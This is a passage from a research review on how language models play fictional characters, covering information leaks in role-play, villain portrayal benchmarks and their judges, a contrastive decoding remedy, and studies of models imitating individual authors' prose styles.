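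The assistant's tendency to be helpful may partly explain these leaks. The open-weight models leaked at 82 points when the companion asked what was said and at 53 when the companion asked only whether the character had caught it. But 53 points is still a large leak for a question that can be answered with "no". Zhang suggests that the cause lies in fiction, which often translates foreign speech for the reader and reports what the characters failed to notice. On this account, a model continuing a scene from the whole record is following the same convention. In support of this, models that Zhang told to write the line as the scene's author leaked nearly as much as models playing the character (76 and 81 points, against 82 and 87). But the models writing as the author were also assistant-tuned, so the result doesn't rule out post-training as a cause.

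If Zhang is right, base models should leak too, perhaps more, since nobody has trained them to obey a flag in a record. Most proprietary models leak at low rates, which also suggests that further training can fix the problem. The leaks reveal the prompt's content in the character's own voice, so this failure is the least connected to the assistant persona.

Hidden reasoning does not reliably prevent these slips. With reasoning switched on, seven open-weight models overall leaked foreign speech as much as before. Leaks of unheard speech fell by 8.5 points on average, almost entirely because of Qwen3.8 27B. GLM-4.7-Flash worsened from 63 to 89 on foreign speech. Among the proprietary models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 26 to 3 on foreign speech when Zhang raised its reasoning effort.

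The remedy that worked was to remove the secret from the prompt and leave only what the character could perceive. If Alex hides something out of the character's sight, the edited prompt describes Alex as appearing to put something away. In the minimal format, this cut the average leak across all 11 models from 61 points to zero, and the characters still reported what they were allowed to know. Deleting the event altogether also stopped the leaks, but characters mentioned the visible part of it in only 32 per cent of replies, compared with 100 per cent with the edited version.

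This remedy needs a program that tracks who can perceive what, and a person telling a story in ordinary prose has no such record. The fallback is to ask the model to list what the character can perceive and then answer from that list. This cut leaks by 65 per cent on average, but it failed when the list was wrong. GLM-4.7-Flash, for instance, included the secret in 91 per cent of its lists for foreign speech.

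### What a character profile has to contain

Some apparent leakage may come from a vague character description. If a user asks for Harry Potter without saying how old he is, a generic Harry isn't necessarily a sign of the assistant's voice. Song and colleagues tested this with characters who change over a novel, writing situations and asking the same question about each at several points in the story. In one, a former bully contacts Harry ten years later and asks for help. Harry should refuse early in the series, hesitate in the middle and accept near the end.

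One benchmark has 4,854 questions about characters at particular points in 19 novels. Researchers tested six tuned models on five of the books, and an LLM judge scored each answer from 1 to 100 against a reference for that point in the story. The models received different background material, including chapter summaries, passages retrieved from the novel, and an outline of how the character had changed up to that chapter. The outline gave the best overall score for every model, 2.2 to 8.4 points ahead of the best alternative. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 62.4 with the outline, 57.7 with the best alternative, and 52.4 with only the character's name and the chapter. The outline's advantage was only half a point for scenes taken from the book but nearly eight points for situations set outside the book's world, where no passage could supply the answer.

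In a further test, an outline of a different character from the same novel gave no benefit on two of the three models, so the outline's format alone wasn't enough. But a version about 40 times shorter, with little more than the name of each change and the character's current stage, came within 2.6 points of the full outline for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3 32B. These models could apparently play the character at the right stage once they knew which stage it was. Missing information seems to explain this failure better than tuning does, although a score of 62 out of 100 leaves plenty of room for other causes.

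Jun and colleagues studied which parts of a written profile a model fails to carry over. They wrote profiles of 211 characters, each with up to 28 fields such as goals, abilities and relationships. About half the characters came from well-known films, dramas and animations, and the team invented the rest. Five tuned models played them in single interviews and in scenes with three characters. Neither the character's fame nor rewriting the profile as continuous prose made much difference, but the character's morals did, as the next section discusses. The models conveyed personality traits such as extraversion well and did worst on motives, especially the character's goals and moral views. A model may therefore get a character's manner right but give him the wrong goals.

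They also compared OLMo 3.1 32B after supervised fine-tuning with the same model after direct preference optimisation. For characters with good morals, the average score in three-character scenes rose from 19.7 to 25.4. Nearly all of the gain came from better stories and more human-like behaviour. The part of the score that measures fidelity to the profile rose only from 15.9 to 16.7. At least for these characters, more assistant tuning improved the fiction with little effect on how well the model followed the profile.

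Wu and colleagues disagree with Jun and colleagues about the effect of a character's fame. Wu's group placed 20 characters, half established and half invented, in group scenes based on books, and every model scored higher on the established ones. Jun's group supplied profiles of about 600 words for both famous and invented characters, and they warn that their result may not hold for sparser profiles. This could explain the difference.

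Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3 235B's score on the English scenes from 22.8 to 31.7, but it also widened the model's advantage on established characters from 3.5 points to 12.4. Wu and colleagues think that a reasoning model falls back on what it learned in training about famous characters and pays less attention to the details in the prompt. On the Chinese scenes, all the Qwen3 models also made more factual errors and contradicted the context more often when reasoning. Each comparison is between two modes of the same tuned model, so it can't show how training for reasoning affected the model's range of characters.

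### How far to trust the judges

Zhang is the only one of the five studies to score replies without an LLM judge. Its scorer checks for twelve objects and twelve places and their synonyms, and matched human labels on 773 of 782 sampled replies. Tone and agreeableness are hard to score this way, so the other studies use an LLM to judge whether a reply suits the character.

The judge's reliability depends on the question. For *Persistent Personas?*, one team member rated 50 replies for each kind of test and compared the ratings with the judge's. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was close to perfect (0.96) on whether a reply was a refusal. It was 0.44 on which of two replies better answered a question about the character, and 0.12 on general tasks, little better than chance, often because both replies were equally good. The decline in the characters' own replies was measured on a five-point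 scale, on which the judge and the human gave the same score 64 per cent of the time.

A rubric can also partly determine the result. The rubric for general tasks favoured accuracy over character when the two conflicted, which tends to make characters look worse than the plain model. Characters also scored lower on a separate test in which a program checked whether replies followed instructions, so playing a character probably does reduce performance. The refusal rubric has a different problem, because it counts any reply that engages with the question as an answer. When someone asked a model playing Michael Scott how to snipe a politician, it explained that sniping means exposing them and "shining a light" on their lack of connection with people. Under the rubric, this counts as answering a harmful request. Some of the early "unsafe" behaviour of these characters may therefore be harmless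 comedy.

Jun and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge both of their benchmarks. One of them, PersonaGym, averages scores for five qualities, including toxicity control, so it can reward a model for toning down a character who is supposed to be vile.

In the benchmark by Wu and colleagues, GPT-4.1 judges each reply against one it wrote itself. A tie earns half a point out of a possible three, so a model that always tied would score 16.7 per cent, and a score of 30 is better than it sounds. On 400 samples, the judge's scores correlated at about 0.63 with those of human annotators. The measure of factual errors is less direct, because another model counts the judge's comments that mention them.

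Song and colleagues report a correlation of 0.96 between their judge and human raters, but the raters saw the judge's score before giving their own. A tendency to stay close to that score would produce much of the agreement. The outline that helped the models most came from the same automated process that wrote the reference answers, so a model that followed it closely would match the references even where a good reader of the novel might disagree with them. People had checked the changes that the references describe, but Song and colleagues acknowledge that only readers can test whether matching the references means portraying the character well, and their blind study covers a single character.

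## Why tuned models play villains badly

When Jun and colleagues varied their character profiles, only morality made a large and consistent difference. All five models played good characters better than bad ones, both in interviews and in three-character scenes. In the scenes, the gap was between 5.9 and 9.2 points, on average scores that ranged from about 19 to 45. An obvious possible cause is safety training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to avoid harmful output. In most of the failures researchers describe, the model plays the villain rather than refusing, but more crudely than the profile calls for.

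### Eight hundred characters on a moral scale

Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Too Good to be Bad*, tested the safety-training explanation with a benchmark called Moral RolePlay. They took scenes from well-known novels and had Gemini 2.5 Pro place each character on one of four levels. Level 1 contains moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean in *Les Misérables*. Level 2 contains well-meaning people who have flaws or use questionable methods. Level 3 contains egoists, who put their own interests first and may manipulate others without wishing them harm. Level 4 contains villains who set out to hurt people, such as Joffrey Baratheon, the young king in George R. R. Martin's novels.

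Villains made up only 2.6 per cent of the 54,591 portrayals in the collection, so Yi and colleagues drew 200 characters from each level for the test. The prompt told each model that it was an expert actor about to portray the named character and had to keep all its output in that character's persona and tone. It then gave the character's profile and a description of the scene. The researchers framed the task as acting to make clear that they wanted a performance, which makes it easier to tell poor acting from refusal.

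An LLM rater then listed every inconsistency between the performance and the profile and gave each one a severity from 1 to 5. Let D be the total of these severities, Dm the largest single one, and T the number of times the character speaks. Each character starts with 5 points and ends with

S = 5 − 0.5D − 0.1Dm + 0.15T.

The last term compensates for the extra chances to go wrong in a long conversation.

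In one scene from a fantasy novel, Maeve, an ancient queen who lives by deception, wants to get into the tower of Erawan, a paranoid king. In the book she changes shape and tries to seduce him, and he turns her away because she is his brother's wife. Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on, wrote a shouting match in which Maeve calls Erawan an "arrogant fool" and he threatens to send her back "in pieces". The rater deducted 5 points from Maeve for too easily giving away the location of a key and 3 for snarling. Her D is therefore 8 and her Dm is 5. Her score before the length bonus is 5 − 4 − 0.5 = 0.5. If she spoke ten times (an invented number), the bonus would raise it to 2.0.

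In a longer preprint of the paper, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) also describe how GLM-4.6, an open-weight Chinese model, handled the scene. In its version, Maeve smiles, hints at a shared memory of home and looks for a weakness, and Erawan deflects her. The rater found one fault in Maeve's performance, of severity 4, which would give her a score of 5 − 2 − 0.4 + 1.5 = 4.1 over ten turns.

Yi and colleagues suggest that safety training penalises deceptive language more heavily than general aggression, which would explain why the models replaced scheming with shouting. However, at least part of the failure looks more like helpfulness than caution, since assistants learn to volunteer useful information. Maeve's worst fault was volunteering information, and one of Erawan's was revealing family history to a woman he has good reason to distrust. The tuned travellers in the study by Kang and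 colleagues did something similar when they recited their private wishes in their first reply.

### The largest drop comes before the villains

The table shows the average scores at each level. The first row covers all 18 systems, counting the reasoning and non-reasoning versions of a model separately. The other rows cover subsets.

| Condition | Paragons | Flawed but good | Egoists | Villains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
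| Main test | 3.21 | 3.14 | 2.71 | 2.62 |
| "You are playing the role of" | 3.19 | 3.10 | 2.68 | 2.60 |
| "You are the character of" | 3.13 | 3.08 | 2.71 | 2.61 |
| Reasoning off | 3.23 | 3.14 | 2.74 | 2.59 |
| Reasoning on | 3.23 | 3.09 | 2.69 | 2.57 |

Scores fell at every step, but almost three quarters of the total drop came between flawed but good characters and egoists. The drop from egoists to villains was only another 0.09. Addressing the model as the character rather than as an actor made almost no difference. Reasoning slightly lowered scores at every level except the first, and it lowered them less for villains (0.02) than for flawed but good characters (0.05).

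An explanation based on harm fits poorly with where the drop occurs. An egoist who flatters a rich aunt is unpleasant but not dangerous, so a filter for dangerous content would be unlikely to interfere with him. Yi and colleagues allow for this by blaming a general bias towards helpful, sociable behaviour as well as safety training, but the two causes would call for different remedies. A developer could relax a content filter for fiction fairly easily, but a model biased towards pleasantness would have to learn how unpleasant people talk.

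### Testing the safety-training explanation

Yi and colleagues also found that models lose the most points on characters with negative traits. The average deduction was 3.41 points for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones. The preprint lists "hypocritical" (3.55), "deceitful" (3.54) and "selfish" (3.52) as the most difficult villainous traits. It makes sense that a model trained to be honest and helpful might struggle with these.

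The preprint also reports deductions for traits that safety training has no reason to suppress. Loyal villains, of which there were only 23, lost 3.74 points, more than deceitful ones. Loyal paragons lost 3.43, more than the 3.33 lost by cruel villains. Kate, from *East of Eden*, and Lilith, from *City of Glass*, share four of their five listed traits (malicious, cruel, selfish and manipulative), but Kate lost 3.70 points and Lilith lost 1.89. If the models could not express the traits themselves, these two villains should have been about equally hard to play.

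The second piece of evidence is a leaderboard that ranks models only on playing villains. Yi and colleagues regard Anthropic's Claude models as strongly safety-trained. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1 came only 10th and 16th of 18, with 2.56 and 2.48 points, although both ranked second on Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two chatbot replies. But DeepSeek V3 (2.41) and Qwen3 Max (2.33) finished below every Claude model, and Yi and colleagues give no reason to think these two had more safety training. They judge safety training by reputation and have no measure of how much any model received.

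The leaderboard scores also cover a narrow range. GLM-4.6 came first with 2.96, 0.63 above Qwen3 Max, and a single extra inconsistency of the lowest severity lowers a character's score by at least 0.5. If the scores of individual villains have a standard deviation of about 1, an average over 200 villains has a standard error of 0.07, and two models would have to differ by roughly 0.2 for the difference to mean much. On that assumption, the best and worst models do differ, but no Claude model is clearly below the overall average of 2.62.

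Villain scores and Arena scores are almost uncorrelated across the 18 systems, at about 0.04. This supports Yi and colleagues' claim that general chatbot quality doesn't predict skill with villains. If the training that raises Arena scores also made models worse at playing villains, the correlation might be negative. However, the 18 systems are all close together near the top of Arena, which makes any relationship hard to detect. Villain scores can also change quickly within a model family. GLM-4.6 scored 0.41 higher than GLM-4.5, and DeepSeek V3.1 scored 0.30 higher than DeepSeek V3. These gains could come from looser safety training or from better writing.

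Comparing models from different companies can't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models differ in other ways too. Jun and colleagues came closer by scoring one model, OLMo 3.1 32B, after each stage of its post-training. In the table, "good" scenes have at most one immoral character among the three, and "bad" scenes have two or three. Fidelity is the part of the score that measures how well the performance matches the profile.

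| Stage | Overall score, good | Overall score, bad | Fidelity, good | Fidelity, bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 19.7 | 15.4 | 15.9 | 13.4 |
| After direct preference optimisation | 25.4 | 17.8 | 16.7 | 7.0 |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable rewards | 26.8 | 20.3 | 15.2 | 7.6 |

Preference tuning roughly halved the model's fidelity in the bad scenes and left it about the same in the good ones. The bad scenes still improved overall because the stories got better, so readers might have enjoyed them more even though the villains matched their profiles less. The difference in fidelity between the bad and good scenes is the best evidence that post-training harms the portrayal of villains in particular. Moskvoretskii and colleagues similarly found that the direction for evil in a smaller OLMo model weakened at the same stage. But both results come from one developer's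 family of models, so they aren't fully independent.

The experiment has two limitations. The difference between good and bad scenes was 4.5 points after supervised fine-tuning and 7.6 after preference tuning. Because the experiment didn't include a base model, the first 4.5 points could come from supervised fine-tuning, pretraining or the difficulty of the characters. Preference tuning is also broader than safety training, because raters may dislike a sneering answer without considering it unsafe.

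### Other reasons why villains might score low

Villains may be scarce in the novels that models learn from, as they are in the benchmark's source. This could explain why models play villains badly, but not the larger drop at the level before, egoists. Egoists made up 27.5 per cent of the portrayals, more than paragons (23.6 per cent), and models still played them much worse.

Immoral characters may also be harder for anyone to play. A schemer has to say one thing while wanting another, which a hero rarely has to do. According to Yi and colleagues, villains also need to use neutral qualities such as ambition maliciously. Villains in the test have an average of 6.8 listed traits and paragons have 6.2, so there are slightly more ways to get a villain wrong. But egoists average only 6.0, so the number of traits can't explain their low scores.

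Jun and colleagues tried to control for difficulty by having Claude Haiku 4.5 rewrite good characters as bad ones and bad as good, keeping each profile's length and style. With Qwen3 235B, the good characters' score fell from 38.1 to 15.9 when they were rewritten as bad, while the bad characters' score rose only from 29.7 to 33.1 when they were rewritten as good. The gap therefore follows the moral content of the profile. But the newly bad characters scored only about half as well as the original bad ones, so the rewriting probably also lowered scores for reasons other than morality. Changing only a good character's goals cut the score by 12 points, but an honest, gentle person with criminal goals is a contradictory character that a human actor might also find difficult.

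Bias in the LLM judge is unlikely to explain the whole gap between scores for good and bad characters. The judge has had much the same training as the models it judges, so it might favour kindness and mark down a faithful villain. But when Jun and colleagues changed how models chose words, in order to strengthen the immoral parts of a profile, the judge gave bad characters higher fidelity scores. In a smaller check, human raters also scored good characters higher. They rated a Qwen3 model 3.19 out of 5 on good scenes and 2.69 on bad ones, and Mistral Small 3.63 and 3.39, though each performance had only one rater.

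The length bonus in Yi and colleagues' formula may also distort the comparison. Each turn adds 0.15, so four extra turns add 0.60, about the whole difference between paragons and villains. Some of the gap could come from the formula if villains tend to speak less than heroes in these scenes, but if they speak more, the formula hides part of the problem. Short parts also give a model few chances to make mistakes. The villain with the smallest deduction, 0.28, was Monsieur Bamatabois, a minor character in *Les Misérables*. A breakdown of the scores by number of turns would show how much length affects the comparison.

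### One generic bad person

Psychologists distinguish several ways of being bad. *AI Psychometrics*, a study of language models' answers to personality questionnaires, describes four traits: Machiavellianism (manipulating others), narcissism (excessive self-love), psychopathy (a lack of empathy) and sadism (enjoying other people's pain). *Faking Good and Faking Bad in LLMs* (2026) associates Machiavellianism with strategy and long-term gain, and psychopathy with impulsiveness. By this description, the Maeve of the novel is a Machiavellian, but Claude Opus 4.1 wrote her as an impulsive bully.

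In a 2026 paper in *Ethics & Behavior*, a team led by Nuermaimaiti Wubuli tested whether models can keep such traits apart. The team gave moral dilemmas to 404 people in China and collected 2,092 responses from GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek, which it had prompted to answer as, for instance, a strong Machiavellian or a deeply humane person. *What AI Gets Wrong When It Plays a Personality*, a newsletter essay from Beautiful Minds by a co-creator of one of the study's personality scales, describes the results.

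The team analysed the choices with the CNI model, which separates three influences on a moral decision: sensitivity to consequences, sensitivity to moral norms, and a general preference for not acting. Someone with no sensitivity to norms would choose the same way whether or not the act broke a moral rule.

The models' dark characters were less sensitive to norms, as were human participants with stronger dark traits. But the models' characters scored close to zero, unlike the real people. All four dark traits also produced basically the same pattern of answers, even though the prompts explained how the traits differ. The kind characters merged in the same way, so the flattening isn't specific to evil characters. This counts against safety training as the only cause, because there is no reason for it to blur the difference between one kind of decent person and another.

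Some overlap between the dark traits is realistic. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) predicts that Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy go together in people because they share a common core, but that they are still linked to different behaviour on different tasks. Wubuli's models went wrong by losing the differences between the traits.

Jiao, Li and colleagues (2025) are more favourable in *When AI "possesses" personality*. From 4,832 model responses and 370 human participants, they conclude that GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE 4.0 can successfully simulate different levels of good and evil personality. The two studies are compatible if models can make a character more or less wicked but have trouble making him wicked in a particular way. A novelist needs the second skill more. However, neither study asked the models to write fiction, and a prompt that names a trait gives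 a model much less to work with than a full character profile.

Results for the benchmark's easiest and hardest villains only partly support the idea that tuned models play a generic bad person. Francis Begbie, the violent and impulsive brawler in *Trainspotting*, lost just 1.29 points, as expected if shouting and threats are easy to play. But John Beecham in *The Alienist*, the hardest villain, is violent and cruel too, and he lost 3.88. He is also paranoid, withdrawn and melancholy, traits a generic villain would probably lack.

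### Recovering the villain

Jun and colleagues' remedy changes how the model picks each word and needs no further training. They call it field-aware contrastive decoding. The model runs twice, once with the full profile and once with a version that leaves out the fields that a classifier marked as immoral. For each possible next word, with p standing for the word's probability under each profile,

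new score = log p(full) + α × (log p(full) − log p(cleaned)),

and Jun and colleagues set α to 1. Suppose the first word of a threat has a probability of 0.10 under the full profile and 0.02 under the cleaned one, and a polite word has 0.30 under both. The threat's weight becomes 0.10 × (0.10 / 0.02) = 0.50, and the polite word stays at 0.30. The threat started out a third as likely as the polite word and is now the likelier of the two.

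The method works field by field, so it can strengthen some of a villain's traits and leave others unchanged. The cleaned profile of Moriarty, Sherlock Holmes's enemy, loses his goal of building a criminal empire but keeps his exceptional control of his emotions. The contrast therefore strengthens his ambition and leaves his composure alone, the combination that Claude's Maeve lacked.

With this method, fidelity to bad characters rose from 6.4 to 14.4 for Qwen3 8B and from 15.8 to 24.4 for Mistral Small. Overall scores for good scenes rose slightly for Qwen3 and fell slightly for Mistral. Human raters also preferred the new villains, by 0.56 points out of 5 for Qwen3 and by only 0.08 for Mistral. Simply instructing Qwen3 8B to stay in character did much less, raising the overall score for bad scenes from 18.9 to 19.7 and lowering the score for good ones from 24.9 to 23.3.

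The gains suggest that preference tuning had not entirely removed the model's ability to play these villains. The cleaned and full profiles must still lead the model to different probabilities, or there would be no difference to amplify. The sharpened-prior hypothesis would predict this difference, which is hard to reconcile with a model that ignores its context completely. But the gains show only that some of the ability was recoverable. The comparison did not include a base model, so it can't show how much was still missing.

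Strengthening a villain could also make a model's output more harmful. Llama Guard, a model that flags unsafe text, flagged 0.69 per cent of the lines that Qwen3 8B wrote for bad characters with the new method, up from 0.30 per cent. Jun and colleagues take the low rate as a sign that ordinary decoding suppresses safe portrayals of villainy. They warn that their characters talked only to each other, and that line-by-line checks can't detect a bad influence that builds up over a long conversation with a person. The method also doubles the computing needed for each word. It requires access to the model's probabilities, so people using an ordinary chatbot can't use it.

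Another approach is to write down in advance how menacing a character should be and when he should stop. *RoleFUZZER* (2026), a test of whether models keep to an assigned role, includes a lich-king named Lord Malachar, whose rules require him to stay threatening and reject any offer of friendship. If he turns helpful or sympathetic, he has broken these rules, so the judge doesn't have to decide how nasty a villain ought to be. If the user says the safeword "lantern", he should ease off or pause the scene while staying lightly in character.

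## Imitating a particular author's prose

Researchers can compare an imitation of a real author with thousands of sentences the author wrote, whereas judges of a model playing a villain have to decide for themselves how he should sound. Lu and colleagues found that asking a tuned model for an authorial voice moves it away from its assistant persona, and studies of writing style can measure how close it then comes to the author.

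### How researchers measure style

Stylometry, the statistical study of writing style, relies heavily on choices that writers seldom make deliberately. The best known are function words, such as "the", "but" and "upon". Two people writing about the same subject will share many nouns but may use "upon" at very different rates. Stylometry also uses grammatical features, and the linguist Douglas Biber drew up a widely used set of 66, which includes hedges such as "almost" and nominalisations (nouns formed from verbs or adjectives, such as "development").

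Burrows's Delta, a standard measure, puts the frequencies of all the words on one scale. Suppose writers use "upon" twice per thousand words on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and "but" six times, with a standard deviation of 2. An author who uses "upon" four times and "but" five times is 2 standard deviations above average on the first word and 0.5 below on the second. An imitation that uses "upon" twice and "but" five times differs from the author by 2 standard deviations on "upon" and 0 on "but", so its Delta is the average of the two, 1. Real calculations use many more words.

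The stylistic distance between model and human writing is hard to interpret without a baseline, because two passages by the same person also differ. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) therefore scales this distance by the variation between consecutive passages of human text.

A model can also be closer to each author than the authors are to each other without imitating any of them. If one author uses "upon" once per thousand words and another uses it five times, a model that uses it three times is 2 away from each of them, while they are 4 away from each other. *More Aligned, Less Diverse?* (2026) cites a study by Zamaraeva and others that found a similar pattern, with human writers differing more from one another than from any of the models.

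Other methods produce a decision instead of a distance. In authorship attribution, a program picks the author of a text from a list of candidates. In authorship verification, it compares two texts and predicts whether the same person wrote both. These programs are now often neural networks, and they learn whatever separates the authors, including the subjects they write about. If only one journalist on the list covers oil prices, the program may attribute any article about oil to her.

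### Four tests of the same imitations

In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) applied four tests to the same imitations of 400 ordinary writers: 50 journalists, 150 people whose emails are in the Enron collection, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers. The researchers had GPT-4.1 summarise each held-back text, then asked a tuned model to write the text from the summary in the style of five other samples by the same author.

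Attribution counted as a success if the program's top five candidates included the right author. The verification program compared the imitation with the original text. A third test measured how often a text was closer to its author's profile, built from vocabulary and syntax, than to other authors' profiles. GPTZero, a commercial detector, classified the text as written by a person or not. The table gives success rates in per cent for three models together (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick), with the score for the authors' own writing in brackets where the two are comparable.

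| Genre | Attribution | Style profile | Verification | Passed as human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 90 (95) | 60 (69) | 96 | 9 (100) |
| Emails | 69 (80) | 72 (79) | 95 | 37 (99) |
| Forums | 35 (90) | 72 (74) | 68 | 11 (100) |
| Blogs | 44 (96) | 83 (82) | 19 | 9 (100) |

On blogs, the imitations fitted their authors' profiles as well as the bloggers' own writing did, but the verification program accepted fewer than one in five. On news, nearly all passed verification, but the fit to the profile was the worst of the four genres. A study that used only one of these tests could have reported success or failure, depending on the genre.

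The high scores on news are less impressive than they look, because the programs were probably responding mostly to subject matter. Gemini 2.0 Flash still scored 88 per cent on attribution and 94 per cent on verification when it was given only the summary and no samples to imitate. Wang and colleagues point out that the journalists tend to cover distinct topics. The verification test is especially vulnerable to the influence of subject matter because the program compares each imitation with the article that the summary describes.

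The gain from adding samples is better evidence of imitation. With five samples, Gemini's attribution score rose from 29 to 60 per cent on emails and from 20 to 44 on blogs, but only from 88 to 92 on news. GPT-4o's imitations almost never passed as human outside emails, while Gemini's often did, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the detector, GPTZero, is simply better at spotting OpenAI's models.

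Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made very little difference, which looks more like broken conditioning than a sharpened prior. But the models did respond to the first few samples, and ten may be too few to show a slow improvement. The samples were also part of a user's request, where they are weaker evidence of who is writing.

Choosing the samples more carefully helped on some tests and hurt on others. Matching the samples to the length of the target text raised the share of forum imitations that passed as human from 11 to 52 per cent, but lowered the fit to the author's profile from 72 to 57.

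Wang and colleagues also ran every model at temperature 0, which makes a model always choose the most probable next token. An author's habits are often choices that most writers would not make at the same point in a text, so this setting probably suppressed some of the style the models had picked up.

### Copied sentences and house styles

Newer models do not necessarily imitate better. Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, tested how well six models available in January 2026 could imitate Amazon product reviewers. They chose the 100 reviewers with the most consistent style from a collection of 3,227. Each model read three reviews by one person and wrote a new one in a product category the three did not cover. The researchers measured the distance between reviews with a neural network trained to recognise authors. Two reviews by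 the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. An imitation counted as successful if it was within about 0.26 of the author's reviews.

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in 32.5 per cent of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 in 2.5 per cent and Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5 per cent. GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro and DeepSeek 3.2 never succeeded.

Much of Gemini's lead seems to have come from copying. With a simple prompt, its 200 reviews contained 743 sentences that exactly matched a sentence in the samples. When Gupta and Ishihara compared one half of each reviewer's own texts with the other half, they found only 58 exact matches in all. In one case, a reviewer regretted not thinking of a certain brand before buying "the Proctor-Silex", and Gemini repeated the sentence with "the off-brand torture device" in its place. A longer prompt that forbade copying lowered the count only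 to 690. Rescoring the reviews without the copied sentences would show how much imitation was left.

Most of the other models had the opposite problem and reused fewer phrases from the samples than the reviewers reused from their own earlier reviews. People have favourite expressions, and leaving them out makes an imitation less convincing. The comparison slightly exaggerates this gap, because the human baseline compared three reviews with three others, while each model's single review was compared with only three.

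Each model also had a recognisable style, whichever reviewer it was imitating. On a map of all the reviews, each model's reviews formed a distinct cluster, although the two GPT 5.2 models overlapped heavily and Gemini's cluster partly overlapped the human one. A classifier identified the source of a review, either human or one of the six models, about 87 per cent of the time. The assistant voice that leaks into prose therefore seems to be that of a particular company's assistant, not one that all assistants share.

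Some of this signal may be typographical. The classifier's most useful words include "I've", "don't" and "you're", each listed twice, probably because the program treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. A user could remove that difference in seconds, and it has little to do with imitating a writer.

Five of the six models imitated the most consistent reviewers best. An unusual style made no reliable difference. Because Gupta and Ishihara had already selected the most consistent reviewers, the models might do even worse on a random sample of people.

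### Famous writers from a name alone

Famous writers might be easier to imitate, because their work appears in pretraining data. Alsadhan (*Decoding AI Authorship*, 2026) asked three tuned models for poems in the style of Walt Whitman and William Wordsworth, and for tweets in the style of Donald Trump and Barack Obama. The prompts named only the author and a topic. The table shows the median perplexity of the texts, measured with GPT-2 Large, an older base model. Lower scores mean more predictable writing.

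| Author | Real texts | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whitman | 82.1 | 58.7 | 69.2 | 83.5 |
| Wordsworth | 110.8 | 61.9 | 100.0 | 111.3 |
| Trump | 65.3 | 38.3 | 52.2 | 31.9 |
| Obama | 63.8 | 27.6 | 25.4 | 17.9 |

Claude's poems match both poets closely, but they vary much less as a set. Alsadhan also reports the number of different words as a share of all words, which was 0.115 for Whitman's 300 poems and 0.054 for Claude's 300 imitations. The two sets were about the same length, and these shares correspond to about 7,400 different words for Whitman and 3,300 for Claude. Claude could write a single poem of about the right difficulty, but it reused the same vocabulary across poems. The difference was almost as large for Wordsworth.

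The models also changed the mood of the tweets. On a scale from 0 to 100, where higher scores mean a more positive tone, Obama's real tweets had a median of 20.23 and GPT-4o's imitations had a median of 97. Trump's real tweets had the same median as Obama's, which suggests that the software gives a default score to tweets with no emotional words. If so, Obama's low score reflects neutral tweets rather than gloomy ones, and GPT-4o added cheerful words to them. GPT-4o's imitations of Trump were also very positive, at 76, but Gemini's scored 3, far more negative than his real tweets, so the assistant's cheerfulness can't account for every error.

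### Base and tuned models continuing the same texts

These three studies tested only tuned models, so they can't show whether tuning caused the failures. The best evidence on this comes from *Do LLMs write like humans?* (Reinhart, Markey and colleagues, 2024; published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), a study of grammar and vocabulary that was not designed to test imitation of particular authors. The researchers gave models about the first 500 words of a human text and asked for 500 more in the same style. The texts included fiction, news, academic writing, blogs, speech and film scripts. The researchers then compared each continuation with what the human had written next, using 8,290 texts for which every model gave a usable response.

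The study covered two sizes of Llama 3, 8B and 70B, each in a base and a tuned version. It also included GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini, for which no base version is available. The rates in the table are relative to human writing.

| Measure | Llama 3, base | Llama 3, tuned | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present participial clauses ("leaning on his agility") | close to human | at least 2 times | 5.3 times |
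| Nominalisations | close to human | at least 1.5 times | 2.1 times |
| Most overused word, larger model | "bananas", 31 times | "unease", 63 times | "camaraderie", 162 times |
| Most overused word, smaller model | "Deborah", 52 times | "unease", 101 times | "camaraderie", 171 times |
| Accuracy of a simple classifier at telling the model from a human | about 75% | roughly 93–98% | roughly 93–98% |

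The smaller base model overused "Deborah" mainly because it got stuck and repeated the name 308 times in one document, whereas the tuned models used the same literary vocabulary in many genres. "Tapestry" appeared in 23 per cent of GPT-4o's texts, although few academic papers or television scripts contain it. Larger models were no closer to human style than smaller ones.

Base models' prose can still be distinguished from people's. When Reinhart and colleagues trained a more flexible classifier to sort texts into seven sources (people and the six models), it misclassified only 4.2 per cent of model texts as human. Even if all of those came from the two base models, only about one base text in eight passed as human. All the Llama models, base and tuned, also used words such as "barely" and "nearly" less than people do, so post-training did not introduce that difference.

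The comparison supports the view that tuning narrows style, but it provides less evidence about how well models imitate individual authors. A base model could use participial clauses at the right overall rate across 8,290 texts and still use too many for one writer and too few for another. Attribution or verification tests on the same continuations would show whether the base models also followed each author more closely than the tuned models did.

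### Training a tuned model on one author's books

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, used human readers. They recruited 28 writers from leading creative writing programmes in the United States and asked them to imitate 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie, in excerpts of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same task. For each author, the writers and models received 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what the new excerpt should contain.

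The researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe the content of each, and trained that author's copy to turn each description back into the original passage.

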